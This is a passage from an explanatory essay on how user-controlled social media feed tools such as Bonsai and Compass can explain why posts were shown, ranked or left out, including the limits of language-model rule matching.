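Even the last answer is easy to check, because Bonsai calculates popularity as likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies. If Daniel's photos have 20 likes and 4 replies, they get 28 points. A post with 10 likes and 8 reposts gets 34. Ruth could see why the second post ranked higher on popularity, and she could choose a different order if she disagreed with the formula.

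However, Bonsai didn't give its users such answers. Users could usually connect a post to something they had written, but not to its source. One asked to see how the system got from, say, 3,000 posts to 2,000, to understand what it had left out. El Malki and colleagues recommend letting people trace posts back to their preferences and preview the effect of a change, but a trace that starts from a visible post, like Facebook's panel, can't explain why other posts didn't appear.

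The scoring step is also less transparent than it looks. Ruth can read the rule "never show politics," but a language model decides which posts are political. If Daniel joked in his caption that the baby had been elected head of the household, the model might remove the photos. The explanation "it matched your rule" would then accurately describe the model's decision, even though the decision was wrong. When people checked a sample of posts in the feeds for Bonsai's developers, they judged 70% relevant and said that 7% should have been excluded. Measuring how many posts the system wrongly removes would require checking the ones it left out.

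Compass has a different limitation because it works on top of a recommender it doesn't control. It can show people that it hid a video because of an "avoid" preference, but if YouTube never recommended a video, the extension has no record of why. Compass also plays videos in a background tab, which may make YouTube's own explanations misleading. "Because you watched this" could refer to a video the extension played.

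"Why not" is easiest to answer when a rule doesn't need a model to interpret it. If Ruth could write "always show me Daniel's posts from the past two days," the software would only have to check his name and the date. If the photos still didn't appear, it could show her which check had failed, much as MYCIN did in the 1970s. "Show me posts from people I care about" might be closer to what she wants, but she would then need an explanation of how the software determined whom she cares about.
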